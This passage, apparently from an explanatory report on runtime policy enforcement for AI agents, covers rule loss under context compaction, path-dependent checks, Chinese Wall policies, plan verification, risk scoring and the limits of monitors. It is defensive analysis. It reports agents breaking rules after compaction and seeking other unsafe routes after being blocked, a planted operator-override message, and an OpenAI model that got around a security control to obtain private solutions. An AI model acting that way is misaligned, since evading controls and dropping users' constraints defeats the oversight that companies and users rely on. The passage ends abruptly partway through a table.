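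Chen's percentages are less certain than the direction of the effect. Each combination of model and condition rests on 27 sessions, and a model that broke the rules in one session in ten would have about a 6 percent chance of showing no violations in 27. Chen also deliberately kept the summaries short. When Chen varied their length, summaries of up to 300 words kept 88 percent of the rules, and the violation rate was 7 percent. With a limit of 15 words, summaries kept 23 percent of the rules, and the violation rate was 28 percent. Few companies would set a limit that low. But long runs go through compaction more than once, and in a separate test the violation rate rose from zero to 78 percent over four rounds.

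### Compaction in longer and more realistic tasks

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studies compaction in runs that last for hours. In one of its benchmarks, an agent has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The instructions contain three rules against cheating: the agent may not copy the original, use the internet, or build its version around the original program. The summarising model was explicitly asked to keep constraints that should persist. Even so, the first summary had lost an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth had lost 1.93. Each summary after the first builds on the previous one, so a lost rule rarely returns.

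GPT-5.3-Codex lost an average of 2.73 rules per compaction, GPT-5.4 lost 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51. Task scores barely reflected these losses. For the two models that can take in about a million tokens, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scores stayed much the same whether compaction came early or late. An agent can reopen its files to check its progress, but it could not recover the rules this way because no file contained them.

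Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. The next summary kept 81 percent of the users' requirements. It lost 6 percent of those that described what to build, 36 percent of those about how to work, and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, summaries kept only 17 percent of rules on average. Differences in the material may explain part of the gap. Wang and colleagues typically placed one rule at the start of about 100,000 tokens of text, much of which they had assembled from unrelated conversations, whereas more than a third of the requirements in the real sessions described the product, which any useful summary has to include.

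In both Chen's experiment and the longer runs, summaries tended to keep the goal and the progress so far but lose restrictions on how the agent may reach the goal. The results differ more on the consequences. In Chen's sessions, a forbidden request came directly after compaction, so the effect of the missing rule was clear. In the runs of Salle and colleagues, the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so losing the rules cannot have caused them to start. An agent that is already cheating may even be less likely to include the rule in its summary. The evidence that lost rules lead to violations therefore comes mainly from short, constructed sessions, along with Yue's inbox.

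Facts can change in a summary too. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another. The summary changed this to an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent then broke the program. Omissions were far more common, making up about 90 percent of the failures studied. Both kinds of error are hard to notice from inside the run because every later step is consistent with the faulty summary. The paper's remedy is to let the agent continue for a few steps with its full context while another process writes the summary, and then to check whether the summary contains what those steps relied on.

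### Keeping a rule in the context

If agents violate a rule because compaction removed it, the harness can store the rule separately and restore it after every compaction. Chen calls this *pinning*. In the main experiment, pinning reduced violations to zero for all seven models, and the rule took up only about 47 tokens. Pinning did not make the agents overcautious. In a separate test with permitted requests, such as an email to a colleague, they completed 99 percent with the rule pinned and 90 percent with it in the ordinary context. Wang and colleagues tried a similar method, in which a separate program extracts the user's rules and attaches them to the summary, and it kept more than 90 percent of the rules.

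Pinning has limits. The harness must recognise that a sentence is a rule, and Chen's version works only for rules that it can quote, which excludes a manager's evident wish for discretion. Because a pinned rule is only text, other text can also undermine it. When a message in the recent context claimed to come from the operator and to replace the pinned rules, violations rose from zero to 17 percent. Adding a label stating that nothing in the conversation could override the rule only reduced them to 10 percent. Attackers who can place text in front of an agent can also make a summary more likely to omit a rule.

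How often the harness repeats a rule, and at what length, may matter. In Serval's task, eight runs on one machine repeated the full instructions before every message, and within 25 steps the model had made mistakes recognising duplicate records in all eight. This was a small side experiment with a small model, and Chen's harness inserted a much shorter text only once per compaction. Still, the result is a reason to test a reminder before relying on it.

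### What happened and what the model still has in front of it

Suppose that in the quarterly report example, the harness compacts the context between s6 and s7. The summary keeps the revenue and profit figures because the report needs them. It also includes two competitors' price cuts and the task of drafting the report and sending it out. It leaves out that the figures came from the finance system and that the company has not released them. When the model then writes the email, nothing in its context indicates that the figures are confidential.

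A second model that reviewed the email using the same context would lack the same information. But the path still contains s4, because summarising a step does not undo it. Similarly, if a summary changed "waiting for the manager's approval" to "the manager has approved", the model would proceed as if the manager had approved, but a search of the path would find no approval.

The checker therefore needs its own record, which the harness updates as it executes each step and which compaction cannot alter. A few facts from each run may be enough, such as whether the agent has read unreleased figures. The policies must also be stored outside the context. Chen remarks that existing tools for enforcing policies assume the rule is still present when the agent decides. That is a problem for tools that look for the rule in the context. A checker with its own copy can block the email even after the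 rule is gone from the model's context, although nothing in that context will then explain the rejection.

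## Why can a step not always be judged on its own?

When the agent proposes to email the quarterly report, the checker could decide on the recipient, the subject line and the attachment alone. This would be convenient, because a check that ignores the path needs no record of the run, and a compliance officer can test it with a handful of sample emails. The case against relying on such checks has three premises:

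1. Some rules allow a step after one history and forbid it after another.
2. The same agent can propose the identical step after both histories.
3. A check that reads only the agent and the proposed step gives the same verdict both times.

If all three hold, the check is wrong in one of the two cases. Let A be the agent, s* the proposed step, and P and P′ the two partial paths. The correct verdicts R(A, P, s*) and R(A, P′, s*) differ, but a check C(A, s*) returns the same verdict for both paths, so it can match only one of them.

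Two runs of the quarterly report can end with a request to send the same text to the same outside address. In the first run, the agent reads the unreleased revenue at s4, and the draft gives it as "about 4.2 million euros". In the second, the agent never requests the figures, so s3 and s4 are missing from the path. The model instead finds and uses a bank analyst's published forecast of about 4.2 million euros. The company's rule forbids the first email unless someone has approved it, but allows the second.

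The correct verdict on an email can change within a single run, so the argument doesn't depend on two runs happening to produce identical drafts. Suppose the harness holds the email from the first run, the manager reads it and clicks "approve", and the agent proposes it again. The email is the same, but the path now includes the manager's approval, which changes the correct verdict.

*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example from software maintenance. An agent diagnosing a failed release has an allow-list that lets it select a new version of a program, record a review of it, and direct live traffic to it, but it must not direct traffic to an unreviewed version. The last action is identical whether or not the review took place. A check of the final result would detect the violation, but only after the unreviewed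 version had gone live.

Zhu and Wang also prove that, for some rules, no check based only on the current action and a fixed allow-list can both stop every forbidden sequence and allow every action that is harmless on its own. They present this as a standard result. For example, a rule might forbid an agent from reading the finance system and then sending an email. Each action is harmless on its own, so the check has to allow both, and it will then also allow one after the other. In 33 of 48 test cases they constructed, an allow-list let the agent reach a forbidden outcome.

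The argument does not establish how often a check will err or how much harm the errors will do. A company can choose which error to make by blocking every email to outsiders or allowing every one. If its agent writes to outsiders only twice a year, the company can block those emails and have an employee send them. Reading the path is worthwhile when the agent needs to take a step often and a wrong one would do serious harm.

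Rules that depend on earlier steps are common. In *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, Peng and Wu (2026) note that a checker can apply a cap on a single transfer by reading the request, but needs the earlier transfers to apply a cap on a team's spending over 24 hours. For the assistant that refunds a payment, Tiffany and colleagues would allow a transfer only after the agent has listed the past week's transactions, and only to a sender and for an amount on that list. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes a checker for agents that use tools, also notes that many policies need more than the current state.

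### Allow-lists, prompts, filters and approvals

An allow-list does enforce rules, but Kaptein and colleagues point out that it uses only the agent's identity and the type of the proposed step. Without the path, it has to either allow the step in both runs of the report or block it in both. Many organisations also control access by a person's role or other attributes, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that these methods judge each request in isolation too. This gap would remain even if the model resisted every planted instruction, because the permissions themselves allow the harmful combination.

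Prompts have the opposite weakness, because they can express a rule about a sequence of steps but cannot enforce it. The manager can instruct the agent in plain English not to email anyone outside the company after opening the finance system. That instruction expresses the rule, although Kaptein and colleagues write that no existing mechanism can "express or enforce" one like it.

A content filter inspects one message at a time. It can block an email that contains a social security number, but it cannot detect whether the agent read confidential data before writing the email. For example, whether the phrase "about 4.2 million euros" reveals a secret depends on where the agent got the number.

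Human approval can overcome this limit if the reviewer sees the path. A person may notice a problem that no rule covers, but someone who sees only the email has no more information than the filter. Kaptein and colleagues add that a company's agents can produce more requests than people can review properly, and that a reviewer with a long record and little time may approve whatever appears. They therefore treat approval as a step that a policy can require. The policy still has to specify when approval is needed and what the reviewer is shown.

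Some products take history into account. According to Peng and Wu, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and Omnigent both have budget policies that track accumulated spending. However, an opinion article from ISACA, an association for IT audit and security professionals, claims without giving data that most companies can record what their AI systems do but cannot interrupt them.

### Which policies need the path

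Kaptein and colleagues list the information that each of eight example policies needs. In the table, "shared state" means facts that the checker keeps about several agents at once.

| Policy | What counts as a violation | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent integrity | The agent's definition has changed since registration | Agent |
| Documentation | The agent has no registered purpose, risk class or owner | Agent |
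| Time restriction | The agent runs outside its permitted hours | Agent |
| Personal data check | The agent wants to access personal data, and no check for such data appears in the path | Path, proposed step |
| Approval | A high-risk agent wants to act outside the organisation without a recorded approval | Agent, path, proposed step |
| Data exfiltration | The agent wants to send data out after handling sensitive data | Path, proposed step, shared state |
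| Information barrier | The agent has accessed one side of a barrier and wants to act on the other | Agent, path, proposed step, shared state |
| Execution bounds | The run has too many steps | Path |

Five of the eight policies use the path. The other three depend only on the agent, so a company can check them once before the run starts instead of at every step. The time restriction is listed in this group but fits it less well, because it also depends on the clock. A run that starts five minutes before closing time may continue into the night, and a check at the start would not stop it.

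Kaptein and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so the proportion of five in eight can't be generalised to the rules of a typical company. In the quarterly report example, if the company has classed the agent as high-risk, the approval policy would hold the email in both runs, even though one used only a published forecast. The data exfiltration policy would treat the two runs differently because it depends on what the agent has read. The company could adopt the approval policy without labelling any data as sensitive, but its staff would have to approve harmless emails as well.

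### The Chinese Wall

Rules that depend on past access are much older than AI agents. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) models a rule for market analysts at financial firms, who may not advise a company if they have inside knowledge of its competitor. The model groups competing companies into *conflict of interest classes*, such as banks or oil companies. Each analyst may open the files of at most one company in each class.

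A new analyst can open any company's files. If she chooses Oil Company A, she may still open the files of Bank A, but not those of Oil Company B. If she had started with Oil Company B, the system would refuse her Oil Company A's files instead. Two analysts with the same job can therefore make the same request and correctly receive different answers. Brewer and Nash conclude that the computer has to keep a record of who has accessed what. Their model uses a table with a row for each user and a column for each file. The rule mattered in practice because the UK Stock Exchange's requirements on such walls had the authority of law.

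*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives an example even closer to the email, a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file and, once it has, block any attempt to send. For a rule this simple, a check that uses history can be almost as small as one that does not.

### Could the email carry its own history?

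One objection is that the two emails may not be identical. If the attachment contains the exact unreleased revenue of 4,213,877 euros, a filter with a list of unreleased figures can block the email without any information about the run. Such a filter is worth using where it works, but it fails once the model rounds the number, and someone has to update the list whenever the company publishes new results.

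A better version of the same idea is to label the data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) builds on CaMeL, Google DeepMind's defence against prompt injection. CaMeL records where each value came from and who may read it. When the agent proposes an email, a policy can check these labels and the recipient together, so it can tell a revenue figure taken from the finance system apart from one in a published forecast.

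In *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, Sandhu (1992) disputes Brewer and Nash's claim that the Bell-LaPadula model, a standard model of military secrecy, cannot correctly represent the Chinese Wall. Sandhu labels each file with the companies whose information it contains and prohibits any label that includes two competitors. He argues that Bell-LaPadula can represent the policy with these labels.

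Labels let a checker judge some steps without reading the path, but they are themselves a record of the path, because software has to label the revenue when it arrives at s4 and keep that label through every later step. Labels on data also leave out other parts of the history, such as whether the manager has approved the email or how many emails the agent has already sent. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires an incident ticket to exist throughout a run and the agent to resolve or escalate it before finishing. CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time and have no natural way to express these requirements.

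The harness could attach such facts to each request, for example by adding "approved" or the amount spent so far. But these facts can go out of date before the action happens, as in the earlier case of two refunds requested at once. Peng and Wu show that two agents sharing a budget can exceed it this way, even if each request included the correct total when the agent made it. A manager's approval can also go out of date if other agents use up the budget while the request is waiting. Peng and Wu therefore tie the check to the action, so that no other transfer can come between them and invalidate the decision.

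Labels can also block useful work if they spread too far. A cautious system would apply the finance label to everything the model writes after s4, even the lunch invitation. The Chinese Wall model has a similar problem because it restricts writing as well as reading. Brewer and Nash restrict writing so that an analyst cannot copy information about Oil Company A into the files of Bank A, where a colleague who advises Oil Company B might read it. Sandhu points out that, under this rule, anyone who has read the files of two companies can no longer write anything into the system, even if the companies do not compete.

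### Could the company split the permissions?

The company could also make sure no agent can both read the finance system and email outsiders. One agent would prepare the report without an email tool, and another would send messages without access to the finance system. Two allow-lists would enforce this, and the checker would not need to know what either agent had done.

Giving the two permissions to separate agents is sensible for tasks that need only one of them. Sending the quarterly report to the auditor needs both, because the figures must go from the finance system into an email. The first agent must give the draft to the second, which then has unreleased figures and an email tool. If the company forbids this handover, the agents cannot deliver the report. If the company allows it, the company needs to know what the draft contains and who will receive it, which separating the permissions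 was meant to avoid.

Brewer and Nash considered a similar solution for analysts. With three classes of three companies each, there are 27 ways to choose one company from each class. A manager could assign each analyst one of these combinations in advance, and nobody would need to track which files they opened. But the analysts could no longer choose their first company. It would also be harder to cover for an analyst who fell ill. A colleague may take over one of her companies only if the colleague has not yet opened a competitor's files, and a list of permissions does not show whether that has happened.

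Splitting also takes more staff. Brewer and Nash show that a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest class, and more if several analysts choose the same company. This matters less for AI agents, because starting another agent is much cheaper than hiring another analyst.

Sandhu suggests dividing the work between programs instead of people. A consultant may work for both a bank and an oil company, but each program she runs can use the files of only one of them. He argues that the firm has to trust its consultants anyway, because they could leak a secret by telephone, whereas a program may contain hidden malicious code. An AI agent has some of the weaknesses of both. It carries information from one step to the next, as a consultant does, and a planted instruction can turn it against its user, as malicious code can turn a program.

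For agents, Sandhu's solution would mean a separate run, with a fresh context, for each set of data. This would prevent many leaks with little overhead if the runs, unlike those in the newsletter example, share no memory. But separate runs cannot do a task that requires combining the two sets of data.

### Could the agent fix its plan first?

Some agents commit to a sequence of steps before they start, so Kaptein and colleagues go too far when they claim that any policy that depends on earlier steps "can only be enforced at runtime".

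In CaMeL, one model receives the user's request, which the system trusts, and writes a plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted material such as emails and extracts values from it, such as a client's name. An interpreter then runs the plan and inserts the values. An instruction planted in the untrusted material can change a value, which is why CaMeL also needs labels, but it cannot control the model that writes the plan.

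Nikolaou and colleagues check the plan before any tool runs. Their software turns the plan into a finite set of states, one for each point in it. Each state records which tools the agent would already have called and where its data would have come from. A *model checker*, a program that examines every possible route through these states, then tests the plan against rules about the order of steps. For example, the agent may not isolate a computer from the network without approval from the incident response team. If any route leads to isolation without approval, the model checker returns that route as a counterexample, which the planning model can use to repair the plan, for instance by adding a request for approval.

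For the quarterly report, this method could find a finance read followed by an outside email with no approval in between, and reject the plan before the agent opened the finance system. This does not refute the three premises, because the verdict would still depend on the sequence, but it shows that the check can happen before the run. Schneider had already distinguished monitors, which observe a program as it runs, from tools that analyse all its possible executions in advance, and left open how much such tools could add. They can add checks on later steps, such as whether every route through the plan closes the incident ticket. A run-time checker can prevent the agent from finishing while the ticket is open, but it cannot determine at the start whether the agent will close it.

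Some facts are still unavailable before the run. If the plan takes the recipient's address from the customer database, nobody can tell in advance whether the address is outside the company. Nikolaou and colleagues leave rules that depend on such values for CaMeL to check during the run. Their method may also reject safe plans because it assumes that a loop could stop or continue after any round.

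The greater drawback is the loss of flexibility. If a competitor's price page is down and the plan has no branch for that, the agent has to give up or write a new plan. Zhu and Wang note that agents on long tasks often change their plans after an observation, a failure or a delegation. They regard checks on the plan and checks during the run as complementary, and think rechecking the whole plan after every change may be right when the plan is small.

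Enforcement therefore has to happen at run time for agents that choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, because their sequence of steps does not exist beforehand. Kaptein and colleagues have this kind of agent in mind, and it includes the coding agents described at the start.

### A real case at OpenAI

Most of the examples above are invented, but OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports a real one. The company was using a model internally, under monitoring, that was designed to work on its own for very long periods. While working on a problem, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful private solutions, and it tried to obtain them. After a security control blocked its first attempt, it took a series of steps to get around the control and told the user openly that it was doing so. OpenAI concludes that each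 step can look acceptable on its own while the sequence leads to an outcome that nobody would have approved.

This incident supports the argument less strongly than it may seem to. The argument is about a step that is right in one run and wrong in another, which no check on single steps can judge correctly in both. Here, a better check on single steps might have recognised one of them as an attempt at evasion. But a model that keeps trying after a refusal can search for other steps that the check misses, so a company can't assume that fixing one weakness will be enough.

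OpenAI paused access to the model. Before restoring limited access, it turned the failures it had seen into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that checks the whole trajectory for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

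To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that those they missed were of low severity. OpenAI notes in a footnote that the model did not always attempt the same action in the replay, because runs vary and the reconstruction was imperfect. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI was evaluating its own product, and it does not give the number of situations, the share of actions caught before and after, or the number of false alarms, so readers cannot calculate how much the monitor improved detection.

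OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it began restoring access. The monitor may not be the only reason, since the model had also received new training. The monitor also interrupted useful work. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since been adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

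## How does a check on the path decide to allow, pause or stop a step?

A checker that reads the path has to decide on each proposed step based on everything the agent has done so far. Kaptein and colleagues split this decision into two stages. First, each policy gives the step a score between 0 and 1. The checker then combines the scores and decides whether the step goes ahead.

In their notation, a policy is a function

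π_j(A, P_i, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where j numbers the policies. A is the agent, along with what the company has registered about it, such as its owner and risk class. P_i is the partial path after i steps, s* is the proposed step, and Σ is the shared state across agents. The score stands for the probability that executing s* would violate policy j. A policy that requires approval for outside emails, for example, returns 1 if the path contains no approval and 0 if it contains one. An allow-list also fits the definition, returning 0 for a listed tool and 1 for any other.

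The function has to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same score. An auditor who has the inputs can then recompute the score and see why the checker held the email. Two runs of the quarterly report may still receive different scores, but only if their inputs differ, usually because the agent took different steps.

### What the checker has to remember

A path can run to thousands of steps, and rereading all of it before each new step would take longer as the path grows. The checker can instead keep a *state summary*, a few values that it updates after every step. If the company has policies on approval, on sending data out and on the length of a run, the summary needs to record whether the path contains an approval, the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, and the number of steps so far.

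Such a summary loses nothing under two conditions. Any two paths with the same summary must receive the same score from every policy, whatever the agent proposes next, and the checker must be able to compute the new summary using only the old one and the latest step. Statisticians call a summary that preserves everything relevant a *sufficient statistic*. Kaptein and colleagues believe that a small summary is enough for all eight of their sample policies and for most policies that companies need. Schneider held the same view of computer security in general, except that if a rule requires a value to equal the sum of all its earlier values at every step, the monitor has to store a total that can grow without limit.

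A summary is exact only for the policies it was designed for. If the company decides during a run that no outsider may receive more than two emails, and the summary doesn't include a count of emails, someone has to compute the count from the stored path. Similarly, a single yes-or-no value for approval records that the manager approved something, but not which email.

Some rules need a larger summary. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for agents that run commands on a computer. Its summary holds a sensitivity label for every file, another label for the material in the model's context, and the agent's current privileges. In the paper's example, an agent may upload status reports to an outside site but must not send out the company's inventory. The agent uploads a report, copies the inventory file over it, and runs the same upload command again. The checker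 allows the first upload and refuses the second, because the copy gave the report the inventory's label. It would still refuse if the agent had passed the data through several temporary files, since each copy passes the label on, so the checker only has to store the latest label and not the chain of copies.

### Scoring the email

Kaptein and colleagues give formulas for two policies whose scores can fall between 0 and 1. The data export policy returns 0 if the proposed step sends nothing outside the company. Otherwise, it divides the highest sensitivity level read so far by a fixed ceiling. The length policy's score rises linearly with the number of steps and reaches 1 at a maximum.

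Suppose customer data has sensitivity 1, financial data has sensitivity 3, the ceiling is 4, and a run may have at most 50 steps. After the seven steps of the quarterly report, the proposed email scores 3/4 = 0.75 for data export and 7/50 = 0.14 for length. The checker combines the scores with the formula

v = 1 − ∏(1 − π_j)

Each factor 1 − π_j is the probability that the step complies with one policy. The product is the probability that it complies with all of them, so v is the probability of at least one violation. For the email, v = 1 − (0.25 × 0.86) = 0.785. The table compares this with three other cases.

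| Proposed step | Steps before it | Data export | Length | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email after the finance read | 7 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.785 |
| Email in a run without the finance read | 5 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| Closing message, after the email has gone out | 8 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Email after the finance read and the manager's approval | 8 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.79 |

The first two emails get different scores even if their text and recipient are the same. However, the first email would score 0.785 whether it went to the company's auditor or a stranger, because neither formula uses the address.

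The combination rule is correct only if violations of different policies are statistically independent. Suppose the company has one policy on exporting financial data and another on exporting unpublished data, and the same finance read gives each a score of 0.6. The formula gives 1 − (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.84. But if the two policies are always violated together, the probability of at least one violation is still 0.6. The second policy adds no information in that case, but the higher combined score may push the email over the threshold for blocking.

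Many small scores can do the same. Ten unrelated policies that each return 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65, although none of those scores alone comes close to indicating a violation. Kaptein and colleagues first write that the combined score does not grow artificially with the number of policies, but later list this growth as an open problem.

These faults matter less than they may seem, because most of the policies companies are expected to write return only 0 or 1. For such policies, the formula amounts to refusing any step that violates at least one of them, which is correct whether or not the policies overlap. A company that wants graduated scores could avoid the problem by giving each policy its own threshold instead of multiplying.

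### How much risk to accept

A company that runs many agents also has to decide how much total risk to accept. Kaptein and colleagues propose a *risk budget*, B. The company tries to get as much useful work as possible from its agents while keeping the expected sum of v_T, the combined score at the last step of each task, within B. In their example, B = 0.1, which they interpret as tolerating, on average, 0.1 tasks that complete with a violation at any moment.

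The measure has to be weighed against the useful work completed. A checker that refused every task at the start would stay within any budget, but it would also prevent useful work such as the quarterly report. Schneider makes a related point about monitors: enforcing a stricter policy than necessary still prevents every violation of the original policy, but the strictest policy permits no runs.

Using the last step's score is a mistake, though. Suppose the checker lets the email go to a stranger and the agent then writes a closing message. That message scores 0.16, so the company records a low-risk run even though its unreleased figures leaked. If the checker stops the run at the email, v_T stays at 0.785. The measure therefore scores the prevented leak almost five times as high as the actual one. Recording the highest score among the steps that the harness executed would correct both cases.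 The run with the leak would then score 0.785 and the stopped run 0.12, the length score of s7.

The budget also assumes that the scores are real probabilities. A single run that ends normally with a score of 0.16 for length exceeds a budget of 0.1, even if nothing went wrong. The 0.75 for data export is the ratio of two numbers that somebody chose. To *calibrate* the scores, the company would need a large set of runs in which people had marked the actual violations, and would have to check that about 70 percent of steps with a score of 0.7 were violations. Kaptein and colleagues call this the central open problem and acknowledge that Kyvvu's product treats its scores as ratings of severity. A reviewer can still use these ratings to decide which emails to look at first, but a risk officer can't use them to estimate how many leaks to expect.

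*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows how hard calibration is. Twenty-three language models scored 132 instructions, of which 97 were ordinary requests and 35 were attackers' goals. Ray used a statistical method to find a threshold for each model that would miss at most 5 percent of the harmful instructions. For every model, the resulting threshold blocked everything. With a limit of 10 percent, one of the better models still blocked 78 percent of the harmless instructions. The small sample probably explains the first result, since half of 35 examples is too few for the method to certify a miss rate of 5 percent, however good the model is. A company with a few dozen marked violations would have the same problem.

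Checks can help agents complete more tasks by stopping faulty changes that would make a task impossible to finish. *Reason Less, Verify More (2026)* found this effect with small deterministic checks on the inputs of tool calls and the contents of a database.

### Before, during or after the step

In the example, the checker examines the email before it is sent. A review of stored logs can detect the same violation and alert someone, but it can't recall the message. Kaptein and colleagues therefore treat review as a fallback for cases where the company can't intercept steps, such as an agent that runs on another firm's service and provides only logs. They also recommend a trial period for new policies, in which the checker computes and logs its scores without acting on them, so the company can see how many useful runs a policy would have stopped.

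A step that is safe when it starts can become dangerous while it is under way, as when an agent is moving a robot. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a checker first allows, modifies, denies or escalates the action. While the robot moves, a second component can pause or stop it, reverse the action or hand control to a person. In simulated trials where conditions changed during the action, unsafe actions continued in 22 percent of cases with this component and in all cases without it. The component detected 61 percent of violations, but that figure follows largely from the detection rates the researchers had assigned to it, which averaged 60 percent. The trials therefore show how much such a component would help if it detected violations at those rates.

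A check can observe a program's effects before they become permanent. Tether runs each command on a disposable copy of the file system, so that changes to files can be discarded, and records the requests the command makes to the operating system. It holds any network request until it has checked everything the command has done so far against the policy. If the policy allows all of it, Tether makes the changes permanent and forwards the request. Otherwise it discards both. This partly solves the problem of generated code, where a path records only that the agent ran a program.

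The observation is imprecise, however. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data from the first as copied to the second, even if the two are unrelated. This prevents missed leaks but causes false alarms. Sistla and colleagues found that a search through all files on the machine could count as reading the secret ones, after which Tether blocked further actions.

### Pass, steer, block

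The checker needs thresholds to turn its combined score into a decision. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. A step that passes goes ahead unchanged. To *steer* a run, the checker pauses it and adds a hint to the agent's context, asks a person for approval or alerts someone. To *block* a step, the checker prevents it, ends the run as a failure and reports the incident.

Suppose the company allows steps that score below 0.5, asks for approval between 0.5 and 0.9, and blocks anything higher. The email in the run without the finance read scores 0.325 and passes, while the email with the unreleased figures scores 0.785 and waits for the manager's approval. If the manager approves it, the approval becomes a step in the path that later checks can read.

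But with the sample formulas, the approval would not release the email. The data export policy uses only the highest sensitivity so far, which the approval does not change, and the length score rises because the path is one step longer. The new score is 0.79, so the checker would request the manager's approval again. To prevent this, the data export policy must return 0 once the path contains an approval for this particular email. The combined score then falls to 0.16, and the email goes out.

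A hint in the context is weaker than approval because the model may follow or ignore it. The checker therefore has to examine whatever the agent proposes next as strictly as before.

Approval also becomes less useful when it is requested too often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users who stop paying close attention after many requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. This figure alone is weak evidence of habitual approval, because most of the requests probably concern harmless commands, and Anthropic reported it while explaining why it had made review by another model the default. Still, the risk of habitual approval is a good reason to request approval only when the path gives cause for concern, and to show the manager that cause, such as the finance read at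 s4.

Ending the run after a violation is harsh, and many products let the agent continue. In Claude Code's auto mode, the user eventually gets a permission request if the agent keeps proposing blocked actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. An agent that continues may find an acceptable way to finish the task, or another harmful one. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents (2026)* reports that agents found other unsafe routes after a checker blocked the direct one.

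Ray measured what happens when an agent continues under a checker. A small model worked through 949 tasks, some with planted instructions, first without a checker and then with each of two checkers.

| | Successful attacks | Tool calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 45 of 949 | none | 25.4% |
| Lenient checker | 30 of 949 | 12% | 24.3% |
| Strict checker | 4 of 949 | 78% | 18.0% |

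The strict checker prevented most attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. The lenient one interfered little with the agent's work, but its effect on attacks was small enough to be due to chance. When Ray compared runs of the same 389 tasks with and without the strict checker, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 succeeded only with it. For the lenient checker, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a checker to the agent's response to being blocked, though some may be coincidence, since agents vary between runs. Either way, a company has to run the agent with the checker in place to find out how well the checker will perform. Applying it to logs of old runs isn't enough, because the agent in those logs never had to react to a refusal.

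### What a checker can enforce by refusing

Schneider proved that a monitor that can only watch a program's steps and stop the program before a violation can enforce only *safety properties*, rules that a particular bad thing never happens. It must be possible to judge each run on its own against such a rule. Every violation must show up after a finite number of steps, and nothing the program does afterwards may repair it. The rule against emailing unreleased figures without approval meets these conditions. The violation occurs when the email goes out, and no later step can undo it.

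A checker that must decide on each step as it comes cannot enforce a rule that something good must eventually happen. Schneider's example is a seller who has to provide a service after the customer has paid. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else after the payment, but it can't make the seller deliver. Ray applies this to agents with the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. If the checker allows the payment, the money is gone and the confirmation may never come. If it refuses the payment, it also stops runs in which the agent would have sent the confirmation. A monitor could enforce the rule if it were able to hold the payment back until the confirmation arrived.

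Deadlines raise a similar problem. Schneider concludes that a monitor can enforce a limit on the number of steps but not a limit in seconds, because it can stop a program but can't stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) refines this by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. A monitor can enforce a rule against logging in within three minutes of a failure, because it observes the failure and can refuse the login. It can't enforce a rule that every request must be answered within three minutes. For the quarterly report, a checker can therefore guarantee that the agent sends no email after office hours, but not that the report arrives by Friday.

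A check on the path also can't enforce rules that depend on comparing runs. Suppose a company forbids its agent to let a customer's nationality affect the size of a refund. A single run shows what one customer received, but not what a customer from another country would have received. Schneider's example is the flow of secret information, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the program would have produced if the secret had been different. *Local Allow, Global Deny (2026)* applies the same limit to the checkers used with AI agents. A company can look for such differences by comparing many stored runs, but only after it has paid the refunds.

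Giving the checker more ways to respond does not remove these limits. Schneider found that a checker that can notify the program of a violation instead of halting it cannot enforce any additional policies. Ray reached the same conclusion about checkers that replace a forbidden action with a permitted one. Such responses can still save a run that would otherwise have failed.

### Rules or a model as judge

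A deterministic rule can test whether the agent read the finance system, because the path records it. Other questions, such as whether a paragraph hints at a bad quarter or a change to a program is malicious, depend on meaning, so many products use a second language model to read the proposed step, often with some of the path, and judge it. OpenAI's monitor for long runs, described earlier, reads the whole path to recognise attempts at evasion.

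Kaptein and colleagues object that such a judge may give different verdicts on the same path, which would make its decisions impossible to reproduce. They suggest recording the judge's answer as its own step in the path, where a deterministic policy can read it. An auditor could then recompute the decision from the recorded answer, even if the judge would answer differently a second time.

Sistla and colleagues compared the two approaches on recorded runs from two collections of programming and system administration tasks. In some runs the agent also pursued a harmful goal, and in others it did only the assigned task. Tether applied 24 rules, with labels for the files and sites in each task. They ran the judge, Claude Code's auto mode on Claude Sonnet 5, once with its default instructions and once with Tether's policy added.

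| Checker | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
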